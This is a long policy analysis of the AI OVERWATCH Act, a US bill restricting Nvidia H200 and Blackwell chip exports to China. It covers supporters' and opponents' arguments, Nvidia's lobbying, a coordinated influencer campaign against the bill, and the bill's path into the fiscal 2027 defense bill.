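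The researchers' argument about AI models is stronger. China's best models come from commercial companies, many of them trained on American chips, and the PLA is trying to use those models for data analysis, propaganda and drone control. If H200s helped DeepSeek train a better model, the PLA could benefit without having the chips itself. Checking customers would not prevent this, because DeepSeek could use every chip as promised and then release the model for anyone to download. This is a good reason to limit how much computing power China gets, but it does little to justify a licensing system that depends on finding harmless buyers.

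Feith also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a midpoint near 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Reuters found that two universities close to the PLA had bought the company's servers. The smuggling shows strong Chinese demand for American chips, but the AI OVERWATCH Act mostly deals with export licenses, which smugglers evade. Feith acknowledged this limit by recommending the act as part of a set of bills that included the Chip Security Act, to deal with smuggling, and the Remote Access Security Act, to deal with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

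### Why supporters would not leave it to the president

The main evidence for the bill is the administration's own record. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative policy group American Compass, opened his January testimony with a passage on the need to deny foreign adversaries advanced computing power. He then said he had copied it from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Five months after publishing that plan, the administration approved the H200. Cass thought business executives had "seemingly reshaped" policy for short-term profit. The reversal is a matter of public record, but Cass had no inside account of how it came about, so his explanation is an inference.

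Feith gave a clearer example of security policy giving way to diplomacy. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, urged Congress in the *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) to reject any such concession in the current trade talks.

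Trump denied making that trade. According to MeriTalk, he said the H200 sales would take place under conditions that preserved strong national security, and he also announced the 25% share for the United States and Xi Jinping's positive response. Someone who accepts the White House view that the sales give America leverage will not think they sacrifice security. Pottinger responded to that view by citing an interview in Chinese state media, in which a leader of the country's semiconductor association said that China imported technology to catch up and would keep developing its own.

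A statute would be harder to loosen than the January rule, which BIS wrote without a vote in Congress and could relax the same way. A president who wanted to change a statute would need Congress to agree. Mast's comparison with arms sales also led him to favor legislation, and Finer, from the other party, thought export controls worked best when Congress and the president reinforced each other.

The argument is stronger for the Blackwell ban than for the review of H200 sales. Supporters' best evidence concerns the total computing power China would acquire, but the January bill does not limit total H200 sales. Only the January rule does, and BIS can rewrite it. The bill's certifications would not limit the total either if officials judged each order separately.

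### Different reasons for the same bill

Republican sponsors presented the bill as a way to carry out Trump's policy. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Banks said it would "bolster President Trump's national security strategy," and the summary said the ban on the strongest chips would write Trump's own prohibition into law. That was accurate for Blackwell, which Trump had said should stay out of China, but less so for the H200. Roll Call reported that Mast told Sacks on social media that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s but "I advise the opposite."

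Democrats were freer to attack the decision. On December 22, 2025, Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts demanded the Commerce Department's records on it (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). Meeks relied on the 2018 export control law, whose stated policy is to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. He also quoted the administration's own Justice Department, which had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications," according to Fox News. Warren saw Nvidia's sales as a threat to other American firms as well as to security. She feared that China would use American technology, copy it and then drive American companies out of business.

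Nvidia drew criticism from the right as well as the left. Cass devoted part of his testimony to Huang's friendly remarks about China and told the committee that elected representatives, not multinational corporations, should set national policy.

The outside groups also differed in emphasis. FDD Action, which campaigns for a tougher foreign policy, stressed the Chinese military and intelligence services. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy advocacy group, also valued the faster exports to allies. Its president, Brad Carson, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) that chips were strategic technologies, not ordinary exports. Axios reported that before the markup his group gave Republicans a fact sheet in which it argued that the bill would advance Trump's AI plan. American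 Compass saw chip sales as a repeat of an older mistake, in which American companies gave up technological leads to China for quick profits.

### A ban on H200s, or a review

Meeks introduced his alternative, *H.R. 6879* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on the same day as Mast's bill. It would prohibit sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200, to countries of concern (Roy, *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China*, 2025). All 14 original sponsors were Democrats.

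Opinions of the H200 were less neatly divided than that list of sponsors. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee and a sponsor of Mast's bill, said the United States should "starve China of the compute" and not voluntarily make up its shortfall. Pottinger wanted Congress to reverse the H200 decision altogether. He thought the officials who added conditions to the January rule had made a valiant effort but had done "not nearly enough."

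The case for a ban is strongest if IAPS is right that nobody can verify who uses a chip once it is in China, because BIS would then be certifying something it could not know. A ban would also deal with the military's use of commercial models, to the extent that those models depended on legally exported chips. Review makes more sense if the main concern is volume, as it is for the Carnegie Endowment. A few hundred thousand chips might be tolerable, and a reluctant BIS under pressure from Congress might approve no more than that. But this relies on the administration's restraint, which many supporters already doubted.

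Advocates of a ban eventually settled for legislation that could pass. Meeks did so at the markup, and Warren made a similar choice in April, when she became the lead Democrat on Banks's version. That version left H200 sales open to licensing, although Warren considered selling advanced chips to China "bad in the short run and worse in the long run."

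## The case against the bill and the lobbying around it

Opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act argue that selling older chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and helps pay for American research. They also want the president, not Congress, to control export licenses, and some fear that more political control would make foreign customers wary of American suppliers. Much of the public case against the bill comes from companies that could lose sales under it. Nvidia and AMD make several of these arguments, though their financial interest doesn't make the arguments wrong.

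### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

The dependence argument rests on software as much as on chips. Developers around the world have built their AI programs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and skilled engineers. Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to switch. Huawei then earns less and has fewer customers finding faults in its products, while Washington keeps a supply it could cut off in a crisis. Opponents quoted by Axios at the time of the markup added that the chips on offer were not the most advanced.

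On Capitol Hill in December 2025, Huang told reporters that he supported export controls and shared concerns about sales to China, but that restrictions had not slowed Chinese AI, according to Fortune (2025). He also said Nvidia could not offer China degraded chips because "they won't accept that", which explains why Nvidia wanted to sell more than the H20. The remark also shows a difficulty in the argument. If Chinese buyers only want chips that beat the local ones, the United States has to sell them stronger chips each time Huawei improves. The January bill would end those increases at a processing score of 21,000.

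That limit might not help Huawei much at first. The Institute for Progress did not expect China to make a chip comparable to the H200 before late 2027, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Until then, Nvidia would still have a better product to sell even without Blackwell, provided BIS granted the licenses. The bill's stricter limits on new chips are a bigger problem for Nvidia, because they would keep it from designing a successor to the H200 for China.

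Huang's claim that restrictions have not slowed China is harder to defend. Chinese developers blamed a shortage of computing power for trailing the American leaders. The shortage also weakens the claim that the bill would give Huawei a protected market. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an extra Nvidia sale mostly meets demand that Huawei could not have met. The protected-market claim becomes stronger once Huawei can make enough chips to compete for those customers.

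The projected fall in Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market is weaker support for the opponents than it first seems, because the bill was not in force in 2026, a year when Washington had opened the way to H200 sales. The research firm Bernstein projected that Nvidia's share would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Nvidia has said that the H200 licenses granted in May attracted little interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

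Beijing did much to protect Huawei's market by steering Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers. In late September, China's industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others about their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia workstation chip. That suggests China still wants American hardware but wants to control how much its companies buy. The January bill would probably not cover this chip, since it applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centers.

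Opponents can reply that Beijing turned to Huawei because Washington had already shown it would cut off supplies. That is plausible, but it makes the leverage hard to recover, because after the reversals over the H20, new licenses would not remove the risk of another ban. The Chinese government also objects to American chip legislation, saying in a statement quoted by Roll Call that such measures would disrupt global semiconductor supply chains. Beijing may want to keep the option of buying American chips while it builds up its own suppliers, which is close to what Pottinger warned of.

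### Money for American research

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip trade group, argued in a September 2025 letter that its members rely on sales abroad to pay for research and new factories (SIA, 2025). The letter opposed the GAIN AI Act, but the argument applies to any bill that reduces exports. Nvidia has also argued that tighter controls could cost it billions of dollars.

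Nvidia earned very little from H200 sales to China in 2026. It reported that they made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call. A law stopping those sales would have had little effect on its research budget at the time. It could cost Nvidia more in later years, because Beijing could let its companies buy many more chips and BIS could license them.

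Whether Nvidia loses money when it loses a Chinese order also depends on what else it could sell. The argument about lost revenue is strongest for the H200s Nvidia already had in stock, which few American customers seemed to want.

If sales stay below 1% of data-center revenue, they can't fund much research, keep many Chinese developers on American chips, or add much to China's computing power. Supporters and opponents were both arguing mainly about sales that had not yet happened.

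### Who should control export licenses

Huang told Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet, in January that "export control has been assigned to Commerce for good reason." He thought one part of the government was enough to enforce the law. There are good practical reasons for this view. Commerce has specialists who review license applications, and the president can offer or withhold chips during negotiations without waiting for Congress. Issa had raised a similar objection at the markup.

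Some opponents argued that the bill would unconstitutionally take away powers that belong to Trump as commander in chief. The claim is weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and BIS gets most of its authority over exports from a law Congress passed in 2018. Congress has also reviewed arms sales since the 1970s without stopping presidents from running foreign policy.

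Congress has already barred BIS from charging a fee to consider or grant an export license. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* noted this ban when discussing the government's share of chip revenue. The research service also reported that some former officials were worried about trading security decisions for money or trade concessions. In September, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls."

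Republican supporters replied more gently, with Senator Jim Banks's office saying in July that the bill "codifies President Trump's restrictions" on the most advanced chips. This answers the complaint that the bill opposes Trump's policy, but not the complaint that it limits his power. Without the bill, a president who has chosen not to sell Blackwell chips can change his mind if China offers something valuable in return. Under the bill, he would first need either a new law or, after at least 24 months, a revision of the limits. The two sides disagree about whether a president should be free to change his mind in this way, which supporters wanted to prevent.

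The objection is much weaker for the H200, because the president could veto an attempt to block a sale. The review would make his decisions somewhat slower and less private, but he would lose little of his power to approve sales.

### Whether foreign buyers would trust American suppliers

In a letter to congressional leaders dated September 3, 2026, industry groups argued that even the appearance of greater government control over American technology would do harm. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led the effort. The passages Roll Call quoted were about the Chip Security Act, a separate bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would require advanced chips to have a way of tracking their location. A German hospital, for example, might well worry about having an American tracking device in its servers.

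The AI OVERWATCH Act should concern the same hospital less, because its licensing requirement would not apply to a German-owned buyer. Supporters also cite the bill's faster route for exports to allies, which FDD Action mentioned in endorsing the Senate version. The hospital would benefit from that route only if it rented computing power from an American cloud company.

Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* listed Microsoft among the bill's supporters in January. Microsoft probably stood to benefit, because it runs the kind of cloud business that could qualify for the faster exports. Its endorsement shows the technology industry was not united against the bill, but Microsoft, like Nvidia, had a stake in the outcome.

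The bill would interrupt Chinese customers' orders, giving them more reason to consider American suppliers unreliable. Issa suggested moving Congress's review to the start of the process. That would let manufacturers plan production with more certainty, but Congress would judge a sale before BIS had finished investigating the buyer.

### The White House from January to September

The White House had already helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. Its officials urged members of Congress to reject that bill in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the defeat a major win for Nvidia. Members therefore had reason to take even a short post from the president's AI adviser seriously.

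Sacks made his opposition public on January 15, 2026, by reposting a message on X from an account called Wall Street Mav and adding the word "Correct." The account claimed that the bill would limit Trump's power to restrict chip exports and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. According to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026), the account also singled out Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for hiring former Biden staff to push the issue.

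The first claim gets the bill backward, because under the January version BIS could still refuse any license, and the new limits would apply only when it wanted to approve one. Model Republic acknowledged that Sacks may have been agreeing with the general point about presidential power and not with every detail. Mast replied by praising Trump for keeping Blackwell chips from China and for stopping the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Five days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling such chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Anthropic declined to comment on the bill itself.

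The rest of the administration was less openly hostile. The technical help that Mast received suggests that at least part of the administration was still willing to work with him despite Sacks's post. It was not an endorsement, since agencies often help Congress draft bills they don't support. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond when Reuters asked for comment. A post on X carries less weight than a "statement of administration policy," in which the White House budget office formally tells Congress the president's position on a bill and whether his advisers would recommend a veto.

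Sacks, the administration's best-known opponent of the bill, later left his main White House job, before the Senate took up its defense bill. He was no longer AI czar by June 6, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). He could still advise the president, because he remained chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *AI won't just moderate posts, it will curate reality* (2026).

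The White House next defended its chip policy publicly in September, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Senate Democrats used the visit to demand votes on export controls. Kush Desai, a White House spokesperson, answered that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while the Biden administration let critical technology flow overseas. He said Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history." That claim is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which loosened controls on the H200. In the remarks Roll Call quoted, Desai did not say whether Trump would accept the AI OVERWATCH Act.

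### The posts of January 15 and 16

Sacks was endorsing one of a burst of attacks on the bill. About a dozen conservative accounts posted against it within roughly 27 hours, starting the day after Trump formally approved the H200 sales and less than a week before the markup. The bill had received little attention outside Washington until then. The accounts included those of activist Laura Loomer (1.8 million followers), former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, and conservative commentator Ryan Fournier (1.2 million followers).

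Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, could use it to approve chip sales to China. The bill would only let Congress try to block sales, not approve them. Other posts warned that Jeffries would get a veto over Trump's China strategy, but the House could not block a sale on its own. Another post said that "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored the bill, although every sponsor at the time was a Republican.

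Model Republic, a publication of the AI watchdog group The Midas Project, compared the wording of the posts. Seven mentioned stripping Trump of power, authority or control. Two contained the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners." Two others had the same typing error, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI." People who share political views often repeat one another's arguments, so the common themes prove little. But two people are unlikely to make that typing error independently, which suggests that at least those two posts came from the same text.

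Suspicion fell on Influenceable, a marketing firm that, according to The Texas Tribune (2023), recruited young conservatives to promote political campaigns and films online without disclosing their business relationship. Model Republic found that several accounts attacking the bill had promoted the same films or causes as earlier Influenceable campaigns, and that Parscale's company was a partner of the firm. The Midas Project later found that another participant, Gentry Gevers, had recruited for Influenceable. Johnston, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, called this "not a smoking gun", because the same people may work with several firms or join a campaign without pay.

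On January 17, Mast accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell millions of chips to Chinese military companies. At the markup, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions, according to Roll Call. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, blamed "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists" for spreading lies and half-truths about the bill.

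None of the three offered proof of payment in these remarks. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that no direct evidence linked the accounts to a paid campaign, and neither it nor Model Republic reported any sign of a foreign government's involvement. Nvidia had an interest in defeating the bill, but that does not show it paid anyone. Neither Nvidia nor Influenceable responded to Model Republic's request for comment, and Loomer has generally denied taking money for posts. The evidence supports some coordination, probably through shared talking points, but does not establish who wrote them or whether anyone was paid.

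The posts gained their organizers little in committee. One unnamed source told Reuters that the campaign had improved the bill's chances, and the committee approved it 42–2 a few days later. Mast and Meeks had also negotiated the Blackwell ban, so the vote doesn't prove that the posts backfired. But the attacks gave Republicans a reason to defend the bill as their own. Davidson told the committee that the bill carried out Trump's plan for American companies to lead the world.

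### What the companies spent and asked for

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. That implies it spent about $700,000 in 2024. Nvidia kept up a similar pace in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent $1.25 million, according to Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics.

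Nvidia's disclosures list the AI OVERWATCH Act as a subject of its lobbying, along with the Chip Security Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Companies have to report their total lobbying spending and the issues they lobby on, but not how much they spent on each bill or which side they took. The totals show how much Nvidia's lobbying has grown, but not what it spent against this bill.

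Other technology companies spent more. Meta spent almost $6 million in the second quarter, and Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes selling these chips to China, spent a record $1.97 million, about 58% more than Nvidia. Lobbying by major AI companies rose sharply in the third quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, but these companies were also facing proposals to regulate AI itself.

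On December 1, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter was also a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying. CBS's sources said he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The sum is more than twice what Nvidia reported for all of 2025, but it concerns sales to China in general and does not measure what Nvidia itself spent against the AI OVERWATCH Act.

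By September, Senate negotiators had included the bill in their version of the NDAA. Politico reported on September 29 that Nvidia and AMD had been contacting the White House and senior Commerce officials more often in recent weeks, according to Mills. They wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. Both companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and cause American companies to lose a large market.

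Their approach resembled the campaign that had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, and Huang had unusually good access to the people who could bring about the same result. He and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended the state dinner for Xi the week before. On the day of Politico's report, Huang was due at the White House to discuss AI with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who would help decide what stayed in the defense bill. The companies were still asking for intervention, which suggests that the White House had not yet given them all they wanted.

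Warren had spent months attacking this access. Huang declined her invitation to testify at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11. In her remarks that day (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she listed Nvidia's $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration, Huang's donation to the president's new ballroom, and Huang's seat on Air Force One for Trump's summit with Xi in China. She said that if this was not bribery, "it sure smells like it." The donations and travel show how close Huang was to the president, but Warren did not show that Trump changed policy in return.

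The next month Huang dined privately with Republican senators. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026) asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill bipartisan chip bills. On September 22, Warren wrote to Trump asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations during Xi's visit. She told reporters the next day that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table" and that Congress should set AI export policy through legislation.

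Business groups gave the chip provisions different amounts of attention. In their September 3 letter, the technology groups opposed including Cotton's chip-tracking bill in the NDAA. A month later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees. The AI OVERWATCH Act was not among the measures the Chamber highlighted for support, which ranged from faster military purchasing to longer-term funding for the Export-Import Bank. The Chamber also asked Congress to drop a proposed limit on stock buybacks by defense contractors.

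Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, sided with the chip industry in a November 17 opinion column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026). He argued that a "clean" defense bill, one without unrelated measures attached, would protect American technology without harming the industry. The column is advocacy and offers no independent evidence of what the chip provisions would cost. A clean bill would also have given Nvidia and AMD what they had reportedly asked the White House for in September.

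## From the committee to the annual defense bill, January to October 2026

H.R. 6875 did not get a separate vote in the full House after the committee's 42–2 vote on January 21, and its supporters turned to the annual defense bill. On July 14, Banks announced that the chip bill was included in the Senate's defense bill. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill the same day.

### H.R. 6875 after the markup

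When a House committee approves a bill, it "orders" the bill reported. It then files a written report, and the bill gets a number on a calendar, the list of bills ready for the floor. LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026), a bill-tracking page, shows this sequence for the House defense bill. The Armed Services Committee approved that bill 44–12 on June 4 and filed its report on June 15, when the bill also went on a calendar. The Rules Committee then set the terms of debate, and the House passed the bill on July 22. H.R. 6875's record lists no formal report, calendar number or separate floor vote after the markup.

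House leaders can bring up a bill without a report, so the missing one did not prevent a vote. The quickest way is to suspend the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The committee vote of 42 to 2 made the bill a natural candidate, but the Speaker decides which bills come up this way. To pass a bill by simple majority, leaders usually go through the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the 13 seats.

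Members can bypass their leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign it. Republicans who signed one for H.R. 6875 would have defied their leaders over a bill that Sacks had publicly opposed. Supporting chip controls through the defense bill was easier, since they could vote for the whole package without taking a separate position on the president's H200 policy. That probably helps explain why Mast offered his bill as an amendment in June.

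The House also had trouble bringing bills to the floor that summer. Before debating a major bill, it normally adopts a "rule", a resolution that sets the terms of debate. The minority party usually votes against the rule, so a few members of a narrow majority can block it and halt business. Fourteen Republicans did this on June 30 to press for action on a bill to tighten voter identification requirements (Green, 2026, *Fourteen Republicans paralyze House floor over SAVE America Act concerns*).

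*Mike Johnson breaks through GOP blockade to reopen House floor* (Bullis, 2026) reports that the House adopted a new package of rules on July 14, which let Republican leaders resume work on their priorities. The blockade shows how little floor time there was by then for a bill that leaders had not made a priority, but it can't explain why H.R. 6875 got no vote between January and June.

A separate chip bill would also have risked going unsigned, because Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, Lee reported. The defense bill faced the same risk, but Trump had much more reason to want it.

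### The Senate version and the Banking Committee

Banks introduced S. 4456 on April 30 with five cosponsors: Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire. Including Banks, the bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, whereas the House bill had started with only Republicans.

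The cosponsors' statements, which the Senate Banking Committee published on May 4, did not fully resolve the disagreement over the H200. Cotton said the most advanced AI technologies "must be kept out of the hands of adversaries". Cortez Masto objected to letting China import chips "without oversight", a concern that reviewing each sale could address. Shaheen opposed shipping any advanced chips to the country's main competitor. The bill banned the strongest chips and required a license for the rest, which addressed at least part of each senator's concern.

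The office of Senator Jim Banks, who had also sponsored the GAIN AI Act, said the January rule had incorporated that bill's core principles. This is only partly convincing, because the rule ties sales volume in China to sales volume in the United States but does not give American customers first refusal, which the GAIN AI Act would have done.

According to LegiScan, the Senate sent S. 4456 to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Senate rules put export controls under that committee, even when the bill is about military rivalry with China. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls. Mast chaired that committee and could schedule a markup of his own bill, while Banks needed the cooperation of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired Banking.

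The Banking Committee still mattered after supporters turned to the defense bill. The Armed Services Committee writes that bill, but licensing commercial chips falls outside its normal work. By custom, its leaders ask the committee with jurisdiction before accepting such a measure, so an objection from Scott could have kept it out. Scott publicly backed the chip measures in December. As the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, Warren helped on the Democratic side by supporting the measure.

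The committee also stood to gain from the bill. It would be one of two committees to receive BIS's certifications, giving it a regular role in decisions it had previously only observed.

### How the bill entered the Senate's defense bill

Banks announced on July 14 that he had "secured the inclusion" of the AI OVERWATCH Act in the fiscal 2027 NDAA. He did not specify in the announcement whether the Armed Services Committee had added the measure or senators planned to add it by amendment.

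The dates suggest that the chip measure was an amendment rather than part of the committee's text. The Armed Services Committee considered its bill behind closed doors on June 9 and 10 and approved it 18–9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). It reported the bill to the Senate on June 15 as S. 4784. If the chip measure had been in that text, Banks would have waited a month to announce it. News reports on July 14 also described the measure as "set to be folded into" the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

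But the Senate could not have adopted an amendment by then either, because it had not begun debating the bill. Most likely, senators had agreed to put the measure in a revised text or a package of floor amendments. The leaders of the Armed Services Committee often assemble such packages from provisions that both parties have cleared. Such an agreement helps a bill's sponsor, but the same leaders can undo it without a recorded vote.

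The July announcement also suggests that the measure was still changing. Banks's office described an 18-month extension of Trump's ban on exporting the most advanced chips. The ban in Mast's June amendment had no end date, only a 24-month wait before BIS could revise the limits. The announcement omitted the faster exports to allies in Banks's May summary, but a press release may leave things out, so this is weaker evidence of a change than the 18-month figure.

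### The bills that traveled with it

The Senate's bill was due to include two other chip measures along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, but a third was not in the group that Chow described.

- **MATCH Act:** This bill concerns the machines that make chips. It would press allied countries that produce such machines, including the Netherlands, to match American restrictions on sales to China.
- **Chip Security Act:** This bill would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location after export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had gone to an unauthorized place or user.
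- **Remote Access Security Act:** This bill would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet. BIS could then require a license when a Chinese company rents controlled chips in another country.

The bills cover different ways for a company to get computing power. If a hypothetical company, River Cloud, ordered H200s from an American exporter, the AI OVERWATCH Act would apply. If it bought smuggled chips through a reseller in Malaysia, the Chip Security Act would make the diversion easier to notice. It could also buy Huawei chips, whose supply depends partly on the foreign chipmaking machines that the MATCH Act would restrict.

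That would still leave River Cloud free to rent chips in Singapore. According to Banks's office, the July measure would require Commerce, before licensing less advanced chips, to certify that the exports would not help unauthorized parties use the chips remotely. This would cover a narrower problem than the Remote Access Security Act, because a certification attached to an export license for China would do little about a data center in Singapore whose owner needs no such license.

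The package therefore had an advantage over the AI OVERWATCH Act alone, since limits on legal sales would otherwise push some buyers toward smugglers. But it also gave more companies a reason to lobby against it. The MATCH Act affected equipment makers, and the Chip Security Act worried technology firms that had no particular interest in H200 sales to China. Opponents could attack only one measure, as the industry groups did with chip tracking in September.

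According to Chow, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, acknowledged that the NDAA was an American domestic bill but objected to "inserting negative content about China" into it. Liu said that arbitrary damage to supply chains "serves no one's interest" and urged Washington to stop obstructing Chinese companies.

The statement threatened no specific retaliation, which made it milder than Beijing's response to the 2025 rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which the administration shelved under threat. China may have seen little reason to threaten retaliation over a provision that could still be dropped in negotiations. Liu also framed the dispute as one about markets and free trade, although Beijing itself has instructed Chinese companies on which chips to buy.

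### The Senate vote of July 14

On the afternoon of July 14, the Senate voted on whether to begin debating S. 4784, the bill that was supposed to carry Banks's own bill. Taking it up required "cloture", the 60-vote step that ends debate. The motion failed, with 50 in favor and 46 against, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Banks was presiding and announced the result.

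The count slightly understates support. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, voted no because Senate rules let only a member of the winning side ask for another vote, the Senate Press Gallery (2026) explained. Four senators did not vote. If Thune and all four had voted yes, the total would still have fallen short:

50 + 1 + 4 = 55

Thune needed Democratic votes, and the Democrats' objections were not about chips. Schumer, the minority leader, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the defense bill, according to MeriTalk. The dispute had already appeared in committee, where Democrats cast all nine votes against the bill, as the Senate Republican Leader (2026) pointed out in a statement criticizing them. The vote is therefore not evidence that Democrats opposed chip controls. Half the sponsors of S. 4456 were Democrats, although their party was holding up the defense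 bill, which was S. 4456's best chance of becoming law.

Thune entered a motion to reconsider right after the vote, and the Senate floor log for July 27 shows another motion to take up the bill (U.S. Senate, 2026). These motions kept the bill available but did not start the debate. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, not one that the full Senate had passed.

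The delay kept opponents from striking the chip measures on the Senate floor, where Nvidia's allies might have forced a vote. But it also denied supporters the chance to win such a vote by a large majority, which would have shown the White House and the House negotiators that removing the measures would be politically difficult. Even so, passage by the full Senate had not saved the GAIN AI Act.

### The House vote of July 22

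The House passed its defense bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212. Some coverage gave a different count, including MeriTalk, which reported 219–206. The official roll call settles the matter. The Congressional Record (2026) prints it as Roll No. 278, with the names of 216 members in favor, 212 against and three who did not vote. The breakdown by party in Legis1 adds up to the same result:

- In favor: 209 Republicans + 6 Democrats + 1 independent = 216
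- Against: 7 Republicans + 205 Democrats = 212

MeriTalk's list of the members who broke with their parties matches the official roll, so only its totals seem to be wrong.

The result was much closer than the 44–12 committee vote seven weeks earlier. Picon (2026) reports in *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* that most Democrats turned against the bill because they did not want to authorize more than $1 trillion during the war with Iran, and that conservative amendments lost it further votes. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee and a sponsor of the bill, said on the day of the vote that supporting anything for defense meant "de facto supporting this war".

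The coalition behind the January chip bill split over the defense bill. Mast, Huizenga and Davidson voted for the defense bill, while Meeks, Sherman and Kamlager-Dove voted against it. Barr and McCormick, the only two members who had opposed the chip bill in committee, also voted for the defense bill. Members' views on chip exports could not be inferred from this roll call, which is one reason the NDAA is a convenient vehicle for measures that divide a party from its president.

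House leaders had added another obstacle in the rule for debate, which required the House clerk to attach the SAVE America Act, a voting measure, to the defense bill after it passed. Teresa Leger Fernández, a New Mexico Democrat, had tried to remove that instruction in committee and lost 4–8, according to the House Rules Committee's *Vote No. 404*. Lee reported that Senate Republican leaders had already said they lacked the votes for the SAVE America Act. Attaching it helped Johnson manage his own members but produced a bill that could not pass the Senate unchanged.

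### Whether the House bill had a chip provision

The House version probably had no equivalent of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Mast wrote his June amendment to add the measure to the text the House was preparing to debate, which would have been unnecessary if it were already there. Mast sponsored none of the 19 amendments on which the House then took recorded votes. The short titles that LegiScan lists for the bill as passed include acts on shipbuilding and military chaplains, but not the AI OVERWATCH Act.

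This evidence is indirect. There were more than 300 amendments, and the House debated many of them in large packages, so a provision could have been added without its own recorded vote or without the act's title. But the July reports of chip measures joining the defense bill all concerned the Senate's version, and supporters would have had good reason to publicize an equivalent in the House bill because it would have strengthened their case.

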